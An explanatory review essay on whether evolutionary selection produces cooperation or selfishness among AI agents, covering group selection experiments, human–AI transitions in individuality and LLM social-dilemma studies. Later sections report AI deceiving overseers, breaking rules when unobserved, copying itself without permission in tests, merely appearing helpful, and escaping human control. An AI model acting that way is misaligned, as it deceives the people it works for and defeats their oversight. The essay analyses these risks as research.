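The researchers then gave all five players the same reward network and selected these networks by the group's total score. They still used each agent's own score to decide whether to copy the network that chose its actions. Groups of random partners now did about as well as the sorted groups, and also matched earlier agents with a hand-written aversion to inequality.

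Sharing the reward network reduces both problems with selecting mixed teams. None of the five players can do better by having a more selfish reward network than its partners, because they all have the same one. Each network also played with many different groups, and its fitness was a running average over roughly a thousand games, so luck with particular partners mattered much less than when a single team's result determined who reproduced.

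The two games favoured different rewards. In Cleanup, agents only needed to find others' success rewarding. Harvest produced a more complicated reward network, perhaps because agents also had to avoid overpicking. Wang and colleagues assumed that agents knew each other's scores perfectly, so agents could not hide their success as Mitri's robots did. They also note that their agents constantly changed partners and reward networks, whereas in standard group selection members stay with their group.

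### How a group becomes an individual

In all these experiments, the researchers assembled the groups and decided which ones to copy, whereas a bee colony can reproduce without such help. Biologists call it a major evolutionary transition in individuality when entities that once reproduced alone come to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Genes became parts of chromosomes this way, and single cells became parts of animals. The new whole must itself meet Lewontin's conditions of variation, differential reproduction and heredity.

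*Design for an Individual* argues that existing theories leave part of this process unexplained. Relatedness can explain why the cells in a body cooperate, but not how cells came to live only with close relatives. Ecological scaffolding, where the environment makes groups reproduce, depends on suitable conditions happening to exist, and cells might respond by evolving to leave their groups. One alternative is that agents evolve traits, such as the number of cells that found a group, that change whom they interact with. The paper hypothesizes that relationships between agents evolve much as connections in a neural network change during learning.

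A division of labour can make group members depend on each other. In *Task-switching costs promote the evolution of division of labor and shifts in individuality*, Goldsby, Dornhaus and colleagues (2012) studied how such a division evolves in groups of digital organisms in Avida. The organisms earned rewards for computational tasks but lost time whenever they switched tasks.

Time lost switching between tasks can favour specialists even if they are no better at their tasks than other agents. Suppose each of two tasks takes 10 steps and switching takes 5. In 30 steps, an agent that alternates between them completes two tasks, so a pair completes four. Two specialists never switch, so they complete six. The group gains only if it needs both tasks done, and a specialist gains only if it benefits from its partner's work.

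Groups in Avida evolved a division of labour. Their members coordinated by communicating, arranging themselves in space and passing partly finished work to one another. When switching tasks carried a heavy penalty, many organisms lost the ability to perform tasks without other group members. Goldsby and colleagues regard this as an important part of a transition, because the ability to perform the tasks moved from individual members to the group.

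Switching costs can produce specialists in other models too. In *Evolution of self-organized division of labor in a response threshold model*, initially identical simulated workers evolved to divide their labour when the colony lost time to switching. Specialists also evolved when specialising had no direct benefit but selection strongly favoured an unequal split of workers between tasks, so a division of labour does not prove that switching was costly. *Task switching is associated with temporal delays in Temnothorax rugatulus ants* found such delays in one ant species and notes that there had been little evidence of switching costs in real animals.

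Selection on whole teams can also produce specialists directly. In *Evolution of Self-Organized Task Specialization in Robot Swarms*, researchers selected simulated robots only for their team's success at foraging and did not specify how to divide the work. The robots evolved to specialise in different parts of the task. This partly fills the gap that Waibel's team left.

### Groups that found new groups

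*Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024) describes DISHTINY, a platform by Moreno and Ofria in which the agents are digital cells that can form groups. When a cell reproduces, it can either add its offspring to its own kin group or have it start a new one. Cells can detect which neighbours belong to their group. Medium-sized groups receive extra resources, small ones do not, and very large ones are heavily penalised, which prevents one group from taking over the whole population. Later versions also allow smaller groups within larger ones.

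A cell can reproduce only by destroying a neighbour. In the middle of a group, that neighbour is another member, but at the edge it can be an outsider. If cells evolve to serve the group, they should therefore reproduce mainly at its edge.

In *Exploring Evolved Multicellular Life Histories in a Open-Ended Digital Evolution System* (2021), cells gave more resources to members of their kin group than to unrelated neighbours in all four environments tested, even when those members were not their immediate parents or offspring. Earlier work on the platform had also found a reproductive division of labour, in which some cells reproduce and others support them.

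These groups are better candidates for individuals than the robot teams, because cells determine when a new group begins and no experimenter picks the best groups. But the designers supplied a way to recognise group members and rewarded groups of a particular size. The results therefore show more about how cells can adapt to life in such groups than about how the groups could arise.

*Emergent Collective Reproduction via Evolving Neuronal Flocks* (Le, Watson and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to evolve group reproduction without rewarding groups. Each simulated animal had its own small neural network, had to avoid predators, and reproduced when it had enough energy. Some formed a ring-shaped flock that grew and then split in two, and one of the new rings later split again.

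Le's team interprets this as a sign of a transition in individuality. Splitting is a form of group reproduction, but it does not show that flocks inherit differences that affect how often they split. As the first ring grew, it had fewer defenders for each worker, while its offspring kept a steadier ratio. Le's team attributes this to the offspring having fewer predators nearby. The design also favoured staying together, because predators turned back when they met three or more defenders.

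### Relatives and unlike partners

Biologists distinguish fraternal transitions, in which relatives combine, from egalitarian transitions, in which unlike partners combine. Animals evolved from groups of related cells through a fraternal transition. Complex cells evolved through an egalitarian one, when one microbe came to live inside another and the inner microbe's descendants became mitochondria, which supply most of the cell's energy.

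Members of fraternal groups are relatives, so they have little conflict over reproduction. Rainey argues that their main difficulty is evolving a way for the whole group to reproduce. Clone teams and DISHTINY's kin groups are both fraternal.

Partners of different kinds can do things together that neither can do alone, but each can initially reproduce without the other. Their main difficulty is passing the partnership on to the next generation. Selecting a mixed team of robots does not preserve the partnership if the next generation's teams have different members. Rainey's red and green bacteria had the same difficulty.

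Rainey cites models in which interactions between the two kinds of bacteria could evolve. These interactions evolved to correct chance differences in the starting mixture, and communities continued to resemble their parents even after selection for colour stopped. If real bacteria did the same, the partnership would no longer depend on the experimenters.

### Could humans and AI form a new individual?

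Rainey thinks human societies are very unlikely to become individuals in the way that bee colonies are. Societies can replace one another, but they do not leave daughter societies that resemble them. In principle, an authority could confine people to separate groups, restrict reproduction to members and make successful groups split. But people would gain by breaking burdensome rules, so such groups would probably last only as long as someone enforced the rules.

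Rainey thinks an egalitarian transition with AI would be much easier to bring about. Suppose a law required everyone to carry an AI device that learns from its owner, and required parents to copy its contents to their children's devices. Children would then inherit both their parents' genes and software their parents had shaped. If some combinations of person and software led to more children, selection could act on the combination without the software needing to reproduce by itself. He suggests that copying from only one parent might work best, as it does for mitochondria, where inheritance from both parents could create harmful conflicts.

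One objection is that people have always passed on tools, such as hammers, and nobody expects people and their tools to become one individual. Rainey replies that AI differs because it can learn from people and respond to them immediately, so each can quickly adapt to the other.

The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) summarises a paper in which Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg develop this idea. In one possible future, humans would provide reproduction and energy while AI handled information. They see early signs of this in AI's influence on people's choice of partners and careers, and in growing reliance on it for memory and decisions. These are signs of dependence, which a transition could build on, but people also depend on electricity without forming a new individual with it. The institute calls the idea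 speculative.

*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) sets out more precise conditions. "Autogenic" means that a lineage produces its new partner itself, as humans produce AI, instead of meeting one that evolved separately. Rainey considers three routes.

**AI that persists without reproducing.** Large AI systems could shape which people have children. This route relies on the least speculative technology, because companies already retrain and update such systems. But a person and a shared AI system do not reproduce as a unit, so this route does not produce a new individual. It could only create conditions that make one more likely.

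**AI lineages that reproduce.** AI systems would have to copy themselves with heritable differences and then form lasting partnerships with humans. Both sides would need to do better together than apart, and something would have to limit conflicts between them, such as sanctions or the ability to choose another partner. This route requires both an evolving population of AI systems and a stable alliance, so it depends on more unproven steps than the others.

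Rainey regards AI that children inherit from their parents as the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. For this to happen, AI would have to pass from parents to children by a dependable rule, the resulting human–AI pairs would have to differ, and those differences would have to affect reproduction. Families already hand down devices, accounts and settings, but no such rule exists.

In 2023 Rainey called transitions of this kind "imminently realizable", but his 2026 paper describes the analysis as speculative. A government could introduce an inheritance rule quickly, but selection on human–AI pairs would take much longer. The red and green bacteria went through 35 rounds of selection in 70 days, while 35 human generations of 25 years each would take 875 years.

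The software would also have to keep its inherited differences for that long. If most families replace their software every few years with the same few products, parents will pass on little to their children except personal data and preferences.

Businesses might avoid this problem because they can multiply much faster than people. They already vary and compete, but they do not normally produce new businesses that resemble them. Rainey's 2026 paper suggests that this could change if companies stored their routines, knowledge and training methods in AI systems that others could copy to new sites. Each copy could recruit its own staff and create a company much like the original. Market competition might favour the combinations of business and AI that produced the most successful descendants, and those companies might keep the employees who complied best with the AI's decisions. The people would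 not have to be related or pass anything to their children, so this route needs fewer changes to human life than inherited devices do. However, companies would still have to produce descendants, and a company can succeed in the market without doing so.

Rainey warns that creating AI might not give humans control of the resulting individual. He compares the position they might end up in to that of mitochondria, which lost most of their genes and came under the control of the cell's nucleus. The comparison shows that an essential partner can still lose its autonomy, but not how likely humans are to lose theirs.

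## Does cooperation survive selection among language-model agents?

The ancestor in Clune and colleagues' Avida experiments made no donations, so any helping that appeared later had to evolve. Language-model agents, by contrast, have learned from human writing and from further training in how to behave, so they may cooperate in the first round of an experiment, before selection has had any effect. If they still cooperate at the end, selection may have produced the cooperation, preserved it, or been too weak to remove it.

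### How researchers impose selection

In these experiments the model's weights stay fixed. Agents inherit a choice of model, a prompt, or a strategy that a model has written.

The most direct way to apply selection is to remove the lowest-scoring agents and replace them. A replacement may get a reworded copy of a successful agent's prompt, as in Pilgrim and colleagues' market, or it may read the survivors' strategies as advice and write its own. Advice provides heredity if new strategies resemble the old ones, but unlike random mutation, it also lets a new agent reason about what would work.

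Under imitation, nobody has to leave the population. An agent compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen peer and may copy the peer's model, prompt or strategy. A common rule sets the probability of copying at

*1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))*

where *Δ* is the peer's payoff minus the agent's own, and *β* is the strength of selection. If *β* is 1 and the peer earned 1 more, the agent copies it 73% of the time. If the peer earned 1 less, the figure is 27%. This is selection in Lewontin's sense, because set-ups that earn more gain copies at the expense of the others. When *β* is zero, every decision is a coin toss and only drift remains. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) reports that agents who imitate one another in pairs reproduce the cooperation dynamics of mathematical models.

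Researchers can also study selection without running a population of agents. They have each type of agent play every other type, record the average payoffs in a table, and use the replicator equation or a similar model to calculate which types would take over.

### The donor game

Vallinder and Hughes (2024) used advice in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds in random pairs, alternating between donor and recipient. In each round, the donor gave as much as it liked, and the recipient got twice that amount. Agents would finish with 10 units each if nobody gave anything, and with an average of 30,720 if everyone always gave everything.

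No two agents met twice, which ruled out direct reciprocity. Reputation could still work, because a donor could see what share the recipient had last given and to whom, what that earlier partner had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. The six richest agents survived each generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote their own strategies. For each of three models, Vallinder and Hughes did five runs of ten generations, with every agent in a run using the same model.

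Cooperation rose in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell slightly in all five with GPT-4o. Results with Gemini 1.5 Flash varied, and in several runs cooperation rose for a while and then crashed. In a second version, donors could punish a recipient by spending some of their own wealth to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. More of the Claude runs then improved, while Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer.

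Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society needs a minimum level of initial generosity to sustain cooperation. In the three successful Claude runs, the first generation gave 50%, 53% and 54% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Five runs are weak evidence for a threshold, because even if initial generosity made no difference, there would be a one in ten chance that the three most generous runs were the three that succeeded.

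### Was it selection?

The Price equation separates selection from changes that arise in copying, and the donor game gives some information about both. The selection term is positive when survivors gave more than the agents they outlasted. This happened in six generations of the best Claude run, only somewhat more than half, and in two of the best GPT-4o run. The transmission term covers the difference between new agents and the survivors whose advice they had read. New Claude agents were often more generous than those survivors, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes point out that this difference could reflect a mutation bias, and they did not run the experiment needed to exclude one.

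A control without selection, like Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral runs, would choose the six survivors at random. If donations rose just as much, the rewriting would be responsible. The control would still have to tell new agents, as the original prompt does, that the advice comes from the best performers, because believing this could change what they write. Agents in the donor game also knew that the richest half would survive, so unlike Pilgrim's agents, they could plan for selection.

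### Habits from training

A model can also look cooperative without responding to incentives. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five models in a game with no inheritance or selection. Six players started with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, each player could contribute 0, 2 or 4 units towards a joint target of 120. If the group missed the target, a catastrophe destroyed everyone's remaining units with a probability that the researchers varied from zero to one.

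At zero risk, contributing loses money and helps nobody, yet four of the five models contributed about as much as at any other risk. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave 20 units, exactly its share of the target, and Grok 4.20 gave 37. Only GPT-5.6 Luna gave nothing. Removing words such as "climate account" and "disaster" made little difference. Telling each agent that only its own payoff mattered cut Claude Haiku 4.5's contribution from 20.9 units to 0.3 and Gemini's from 20 to 1.4, but barely changed Grok's.

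A population of Gemini agents with the original prompt would therefore contribute its fair share in the first generation and probably in the tenth. Selection would not have produced this cooperation, because almost every agent behaved identically, but an observer who saw only the tenth generation might conclude that cooperation had evolved.

*CoopEval*, a benchmark of social dilemmas, found that recent models consistently defect when they play only once. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation differs between providers and between generations of models. So an experimenter has to measure the agents' starting level of cooperation, using the same game and prompt as in the experiment.

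### Survival and competition for mates

Agents' behaviour can also change with their circumstances, without any evolution. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) placed 16 agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a grid, where they gathered food and could trade with or attack each other. Each agent used up some food every turn and died if it ran out. In one run where agents used little food per turn, they made 76 attacks. In another version with the same rate of food use, half the agents could propose reproduction and the other half could accept or refuse, and the agents made no attacks.

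Pasichnyk attributes the difference to competition for mates, but the mating version had only one run. That run also lasted 40 turns instead of 60, used a smaller grid and let agents send messages. Offspring inherited physical attributes such as strength, but no strategies, and the same model made every decision. The comparison is therefore between Claude's behaviour in two settings, and provides little evidence about which behaviour selection would favour.

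Pasichnyk also counted completed trades as cooperation, although both sides of a trade may gain. Trades peaked at 29 when food cost 5 units a turn, compared with 11 or 12 at a cost of 2 and 8 at a cost of 7. He compares this pattern to the Yerkes-Dodson law in psychology, which holds that performance is best under moderate stress. But two earlier test runs, both at a cost of 2 and with the same number of food sources, produced 37 trades and 4, a bigger difference than any between the cost levels. The decline at the highest cost also came largely from agents dying early. Trades made up 9.5% of their actions at that cost, a larger share than at any lower cost.

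### Cooperative and aggressive strategies compete

More controlled studies ask models for complete strategies, turn them into code and run the programs against each other. Richard Willis and others introduced this approach as a benchmark in 2025, and Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) extended it to four newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For each of three prompt styles, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds.

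Populations of 12 agents then evolved by a Moran process, which repeatedly replaces a random agent with a copy of another, with higher-payoff agents more likely to be copied. Each copy inherited the original agent's attitude, and agents drew a strategy with their attitude for each match. Zúñiga Bolívar ran the process 500 times for each condition, stopping each run when all the agents had the same attitude.

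Without selection, the descendants of each of the 12 founders would be equally likely to take over, so an attitude's baseline chance of winning is its initial share. The table gives the range of results across the 12 combinations of model and prompt. In the runs with errors, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

| Aggressive agents at the start | Aggressive takeovers expected without selection | Without errors | With errors |
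|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | 33% | 2–27% | 14–40% |
| 8 of 12 | 67% | 12–65% | 52–77% |

Without errors, selection disfavored aggression in nearly every case. Reciprocity largely explains this, since the cooperative strategies mostly cooperated with each other and withheld cooperation from aggressive ones. Errors weaken reciprocity because a strategy that answers defection with defection can mistake an accidental defection for a deliberate one. The highest figure, 77% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, is only ten percentage points above chance.

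Zúñiga Bolívar emphasises another result, that cooperation was the most common winner in 10 of the 12 combinations when the three attitudes started equal and there were no errors. The rarity of aggressive takeovers is a more robust finding than this count, which is fragile because neutral strategies often cooperated almost as much as cooperative ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the standard prompt, cooperative and neutral agents each won about 49% of runs, with neutral ahead by four runs out of 500.

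Prompts also affected the outcome. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was prompted to criticise and revise its own strategies, its aggressive agents earned 91% as much as its cooperative ones, up from 61%. They took over in 23% of the balanced populations, up from 2%.

In this first study, each provider's model translated its own strategies into code, so differences between models could reflect programming skill. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) used one translator for models from four Chinese companies. With the standard prompt, the share of runs won by aggressive agents ranged from 1% (Qwen3-Max) to 9% (DeepSeek V4 Pro). The average was 5%, the same as for the four Western models, so the company made more difference than the country. Cooperative agents won most often in 6 of 12 combinations, but in 9 of 12 with a different translator, which confirms that this count is unreliable.

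These experiments test whether aggressive strategies can displace cooperative ones that the same model wrote. They do not show cooperation arising, because the prompts specified all three attitudes and no new strategies appeared during the runs.

### Larger groups

In a two-player game, an agent can punish a defector without hurting anyone else, but in an anonymous group it can do so only by ceasing to contribute, which hurts everyone. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied such groups in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, using a population of 512 simulated users. Each user chose Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini and gave it either a Collective or a Selfish attitude. The models had written their strategies in advance.

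In each generation, agents met in random groups of 4 or 64 for games of 20 rounds. Users then compared payoffs with a random peer and sometimes copied that peer's model and attitude. The researchers used three games. In the public goods game, the system doubled all contributions and divided them equally. In the collective-risk game, everyone received a benefit if at least half the group contributed. In the common-pool game, agents harvested a resource that regrew only if they left enough of it. The table shows averages after 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0% at the lowest possible total payoff and 100% at the highest.

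| | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Random changes of attitude were equally likely in both directions, so about half the users would be Collective if selection had no effect. Only the common-pool game in groups of four ended above that level. Willis and colleagues did not run a version without selection, but they varied its strength. In the public goods game with groups of 64, Collective users made up 23% of the population at a quarter of the usual strength, 11% at the usual strength and 4% at four times the usual strength. Their share fell as selection got stronger, which is good evidence that selection caused the decline.

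Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups did better because of group selection, since a random group of four is more likely to consist entirely of Collective agents. Variation between groups is not enough by itself, because in a single round of the public goods game, a contributor in a group of four gets back half of what it gives and would earn more by holding back, whoever its partners are. Small groups probably did better because the game was repeated. Many strategies contributed only if enough others had done so in the previous round. An agent that holds back is one of the three others each partner sees in a group of four, but one of 63 in a group of 64, which is too few to provoke much of a response.

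Agents in larger groups also lost more by contributing. An agent got back 0.5 of each unit it contributed in a group of 4 but 0.03 in a group of 64, so its net loss per unit nearly doubled. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of group size from the effect of this larger loss. A version that raised the multiplier along with group size would help separate them.

The attitude labels can also be misleading. Under the strongest selection, only 12% of users in the small common-pool groups were Collective, yet welfare reached 94%. Most users had ended up with Gemini and a Selfish attitude, but those strategies harvested with restraint in small groups, so in this case the model's tendencies had more influence than the user's instruction.

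### Calculating the winner

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, let agents read each other's programs. This could in principle help cooperation, because a program can check whether its opponent's code will cooperate before cooperating itself. All the agents ran on Kimi-K2. Some were told to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds. Between matches, each agent saw its opponent's previous program and rewrote its own.

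The programs inspected their opponents' code much less after the first match. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents moved towards simple variants of tit for tat, which need only the record of past moves. They also played the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and a player loses points when the opponent takes a coin of that player's colour.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner put the average payoffs into the replicator equation. For the Coin Game, it predicted that plain payoff maximisers would take over from every starting mixture. For the prisoner's dilemma, with the same model and instructions, it predicted that populations of cooperative agents and of deceptive agents would both be stable, so the outcome would depend on the starting mixture.

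These predictions describe a population that nobody ran, and small errors in the payoff table can reverse them. Suppose cooperative agents earn 3.0 against each other and a deceptive agent earns 2.9 against them. The equation then predicts that deceivers cannot invade. But if each average has a standard error of 0.1, there is roughly a one in four chance that deceivers actually earn more. The equation also leaves out mutation bias and drift, and it cannot predict how agents would rewrite their programs once one type had become common.

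Huynh and colleagues made a more detailed calculation, using payoffs from games between different models and allowing for chance in a finite population. They found that population size could change which model won, even though every game had six players. With only six agents in total, all of them play in the same group, where the lowest contributor always earns the most, even if the group fails. Imitation therefore favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least. At a 90% risk, groups of the models that imitation favoured would reach the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of models picked at random.

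With 30 agents, imitation instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk. Agents now compared themselves with members of other groups, so belonging to a group that failed became a disadvantage. This is consistent with the findings of Willis and colleagues, who enlarged the groups but not the population. The prediction for 30 agents still needs testing in a real population, because the winner changed under weak selection or when the researchers removed one of the models.

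*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) finds that defectors gain as stakes rise when selection acts on four standard rules. It presents this only as a contrast with the behaviour of its language-model agents, which were fixed, and not as a test of that behaviour.

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* followed 50 GPT-4o agents for 100 generations as their prompts replicated and mutated. Cooperation persisted, though its stability depended on which agents were connected and on the language of the prompts. In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), selfish agents did badly across 20 runs of a simulated hunter-gatherer society. These simulations include copying errors and chance events that a payoff table leaves out. They still need a neutral control, because a model that tends to write cooperative prompts could sustain cooperation without selection.

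The selection rule can matter as much as the model. In a 2026 experiment by Celiktemel and colleagues, cited by Huynh and colleagues, prompts collapsed into defection when selection acted on individual agents but stayed prosocial when it acted on groups. Waibel's mixed robot teams showed the same pattern when they collected large or small tokens.

### From games to deployed agents

People who use AI agents copy set-ups that seem to work, so imitation is a plausible model of how set-ups spread. But Willis and colleagues assume that users can see each other's payoffs, and they leave out brand loyalty and the cost of switching. Their results indicate which way imitation would push a population under those conditions, but not how fast the population would change or whether other influences would outweigh imitation.

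Deployed agents also come from different developers, but many of these experiments used one model at a time. Mixing models can undo cooperation even without evolution. In Huynh and colleagues' game, groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target. When one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, a drop that testing each model on its own would not have revealed. Most of the failures happened because Qwen stopped contributing in the last round.

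Operators can also change the game. *CoopEval* found that contracts and third-party mediators were the most effective ways to get capable models to cooperate, but the evolutionary experiments described here mostly left them out. More cooperation among agents can also be bad for everyone else. Vallinder and Hughes give the example of agents that fix prices on behalf of rival firms.

Some of the dilemmas already exist outside the laboratory. Willis and colleagues mention automated crawlers that gathered training data so aggressively that they knocked small code-hosting sites offline. This is a real conflict over a shared resource, but it is not evidence that selection made crawlers more aggressive. To test that, researchers would need records showing which crawlers operators copied or abandoned and whether the aggressive ones left more successors.

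## Is natural selection already acting on AI systems, and would it make them selfish?

Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition among companies and armed forces will favour AI agents that deceive people, seek power and protect themselves, even if nobody sets out to build such agents. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) that people breed AI much as they breed dogs, and can breed it to be docile. In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned that this control may not last.

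All of them accept that AI can evolve, and that AI evolving outside human control would be dangerous. They disagree about whether competition between developers is enough to produce selfish AI, and about how close AI is to escaping control.

### Which conditions does AI already meet?

Some of the best evidence on heredity comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and publish modified versions of each other's. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg studied 1.86 million models from the site and traced family trees linking fine-tuned models to their parents. Models from the same family had more traits in common than unrelated models. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random copying errors would not produce this pattern, which suggests that many developers changed the parent in the same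 direction. For example, licences tended to become more permissive, and multilingual models tended to become English-only.

In the Price equation, changes like these belong to the transmission term, not the selection term. Model families on Hugging Face differ greatly in size, but a model may have many descendants because a famous company released it, and in that case its success is not evidence of selection on its traits. The study's data on traits also came from the descriptions and labels that developers publish with their models, so it doesn't show whether models inherit honesty or caution.

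AI systems increasingly help to make their successors. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. AI therefore increasingly influences which variants appear, while people still decide which ones to release. Müller and colleagues point out that some models have also copied themselves without permission in tests. They accept that evolution did not produce this ability, but argue that it could enable an ecosystem scenario.

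Hendrycks counts heredity as present even when developers train a model from scratch, because they reuse the designs, data and training environments that worked before. On that view, AI already meets Lewontin's conditions. Developers build on models that do well and abandon others. But makers of web browsers, which Hendrycks uses as an example, also build on what succeeds. Chrome offered features that users wanted, its share grew, and its rivals imitated it. Meeting the conditions shows that selection can act, but not which traits it will favour.

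### The argument from competition

Hendrycks combines the premises that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He connects them with a story in which ordinary companies delegate more and more work to AI because it is cheaper, and check it less as months pass without errors. Companies that hold back lose business to those that don't. Eventually AI systems run the projects that create new AI systems, and each generation takes minutes instead of years. By then, people have little influence over what later generations are like.

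The most persuasive step in Hendrycks's argument concerns the limits companies put on their agents. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught. The less constrained agent can obey the law whenever that works best and break it when nobody will notice, so it should do at least as well. Its owner gains on competitors, and some of them copy the agent. This can happen even if no company wants a lawless agent and each still chooses its own AI.

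The less constrained agent's success depends on what happens when it is caught. Suppose a forbidden shortcut earns 10 units and discovery costs the agent's owner 200. The shortcut is profitable only if the chance of discovery is below 5%. An agent that takes it at higher odds because it overestimates its stealth will do worse than one that always obeys. Regulators can therefore change which agent succeeds by making discovery more likely or more expensive.

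Boudry and Friederich use aviation to show that competition can favour safety. Airlines advertise their safety records, investigators study every accident, and passengers avoid companies they distrust. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They make a similar case for nuclear power, which became safer under regulation although critics had expected competition to erode its standards. But an agent's rule-breaking can be harder to detect than a plane crash, because it may leave no victim who knows about it. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI also has a far wider range of uses than a reactor, so regulators cannot concentrate on a few known types of failure, and that engineers understand deep learning systems much less well than aircraft.

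Hendrycks also doubts that the usual routes to altruism would work between AI and people. Reciprocity requires each side to have something the other needs. People depend on one another to achieve their goals, but he expects that AI will eventually not have to depend on anyone.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models the case where AI still depends on people because it can reproduce only if they return its help. In this model, mutual benefit is not enough for selection to favour helpfulness. When conditions vary unpredictably, an AI lineage may grow fastest in the long run by mixing behaviour that benefits humans with behaviour that serves itself. If AI targets its help too inaccurately, selection favours giving no help.

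A simple calculation shows why it matters how accurately people judge helpfulness. Suppose that being helpful reduces an AI lineage's growth by 1 unit, and that people add 3 units to the growth of any lineage they judge to be helpful. If they reward 90% of the helpful lineages and mistakenly reward 40% of the others, helpfulness brings in an extra 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 units on average, which outweighs the loss. If the unhelpful lineages become better at imitating helpful ones and 70% of them get the reward, the extra is only 0.6 units, so selection favours lineages that merely seem helpful. Hendrycks lists both being useful and only appearing useful among the traits that might evolve repeatedly in AI.

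### Domesticated and feral AI

Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He uses Lewontin's minimal conditions (variation, heredity and differential reproduction) to show that selection will act on AI, and dog breeding also meets those conditions. But he bases his prediction of selfishness on what happens in the wild, where nobody chooses which animals breed. Many dog breeds became meek and obedient, the opposite of what Hendrycks expects, because people killed aggressive dogs or prevented them from breeding.

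They explain the difference with Godfrey-Smith's idea of Darwinian spaces. Evolving populations differ along several dimensions, such as how accurately their members are copied, how smoothly fitness changes from one variant to the next, and how much an individual's success depends on its own features rather than on accident. Some populations are clear examples of Darwinian evolution, while others meet the minimal conditions but lack much of what makes natural selection creative.

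They place AI towards the marginal end for three reasons. Engineers often replace a design wholesale, whereas organisms mostly change in small steps. Developers also borrow improvements from unrelated systems, which mixes the lines of descent. Most importantly, people do the selecting and can anticipate some of the results.

Borrowing is less reassuring than they suggest, because it weakens selection on whole systems but lets a successful part spread by itself. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares it to the way bacteria can acquire antibiotic resistance by copying genes from quite different lineages. A set of adapter weights or a stored skill might evolve for years while developers keep replacing the models that use it.

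Boudry and Friederich call an AI system domesticated as long as people control its reproduction, the usual criterion for animals. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself that competed in the wild. If AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision, they would become feral, and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could be disastrous. They also warn that domesticated AI can still be dangerous. An army could breed AI for lethal attacks while fully controlling which versions it copied, just as some people breed fighting dogs.

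This answers the claim that selection must produce selfishness, but it is a weaker answer to the argument about constraints, because a breeder who gains from an agent's rule-breaking has little reason to breed it out. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that competition can have unintended results, but they see no reason why those results should include a drive to dominate.

They also doubt that AI would evolve blindly even if it escaped human control. A system intelligent enough to redesign itself would presumably plan its own improvement. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares this agent-directed evolution with Darwinian evolution and with Lamarckian evolution, in which offspring inherit what their parents learned. When learning is effective enough, Lamarckian evolution is faster than Darwinian evolution, and agent-directed evolution is faster still.

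However, planning does not remove selection between planners. If several systems redesign themselves using different plans, those whose plans lead to more copies will become more common, whatever the plans were for. Companies also plan carefully, and many still go out of business. Knowing that the changes are planned rather than blind is also little comfort if people no longer set the criteria.

### Does breeding for intelligence weaken control?

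The April 2026 paper *Evolvable AI* accepts that breeding differs from open evolution. It argues that in the ecosystem scenario, selfish replication reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception even in very simple systems, as the parasites in Tierra illustrate. This does not require intelligence. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates far more intelligent mammals. A replicator could also do harm just by using resources that people need.

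Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add that the breeder scenario may be unstable. Farmers selected animals for traits such as milk yield that did not make them harder to control, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help it deceive its breeders and escape. Their claim is about correlated traits, like milk yield and fertility in cattle, but here selecting for one trait could leave breeders unable to continue breeding.

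Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet* that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. He thinks a desire for dominance does not come with intelligence, and that either someone has to program it or blind selection has to build it over thousands of generations.

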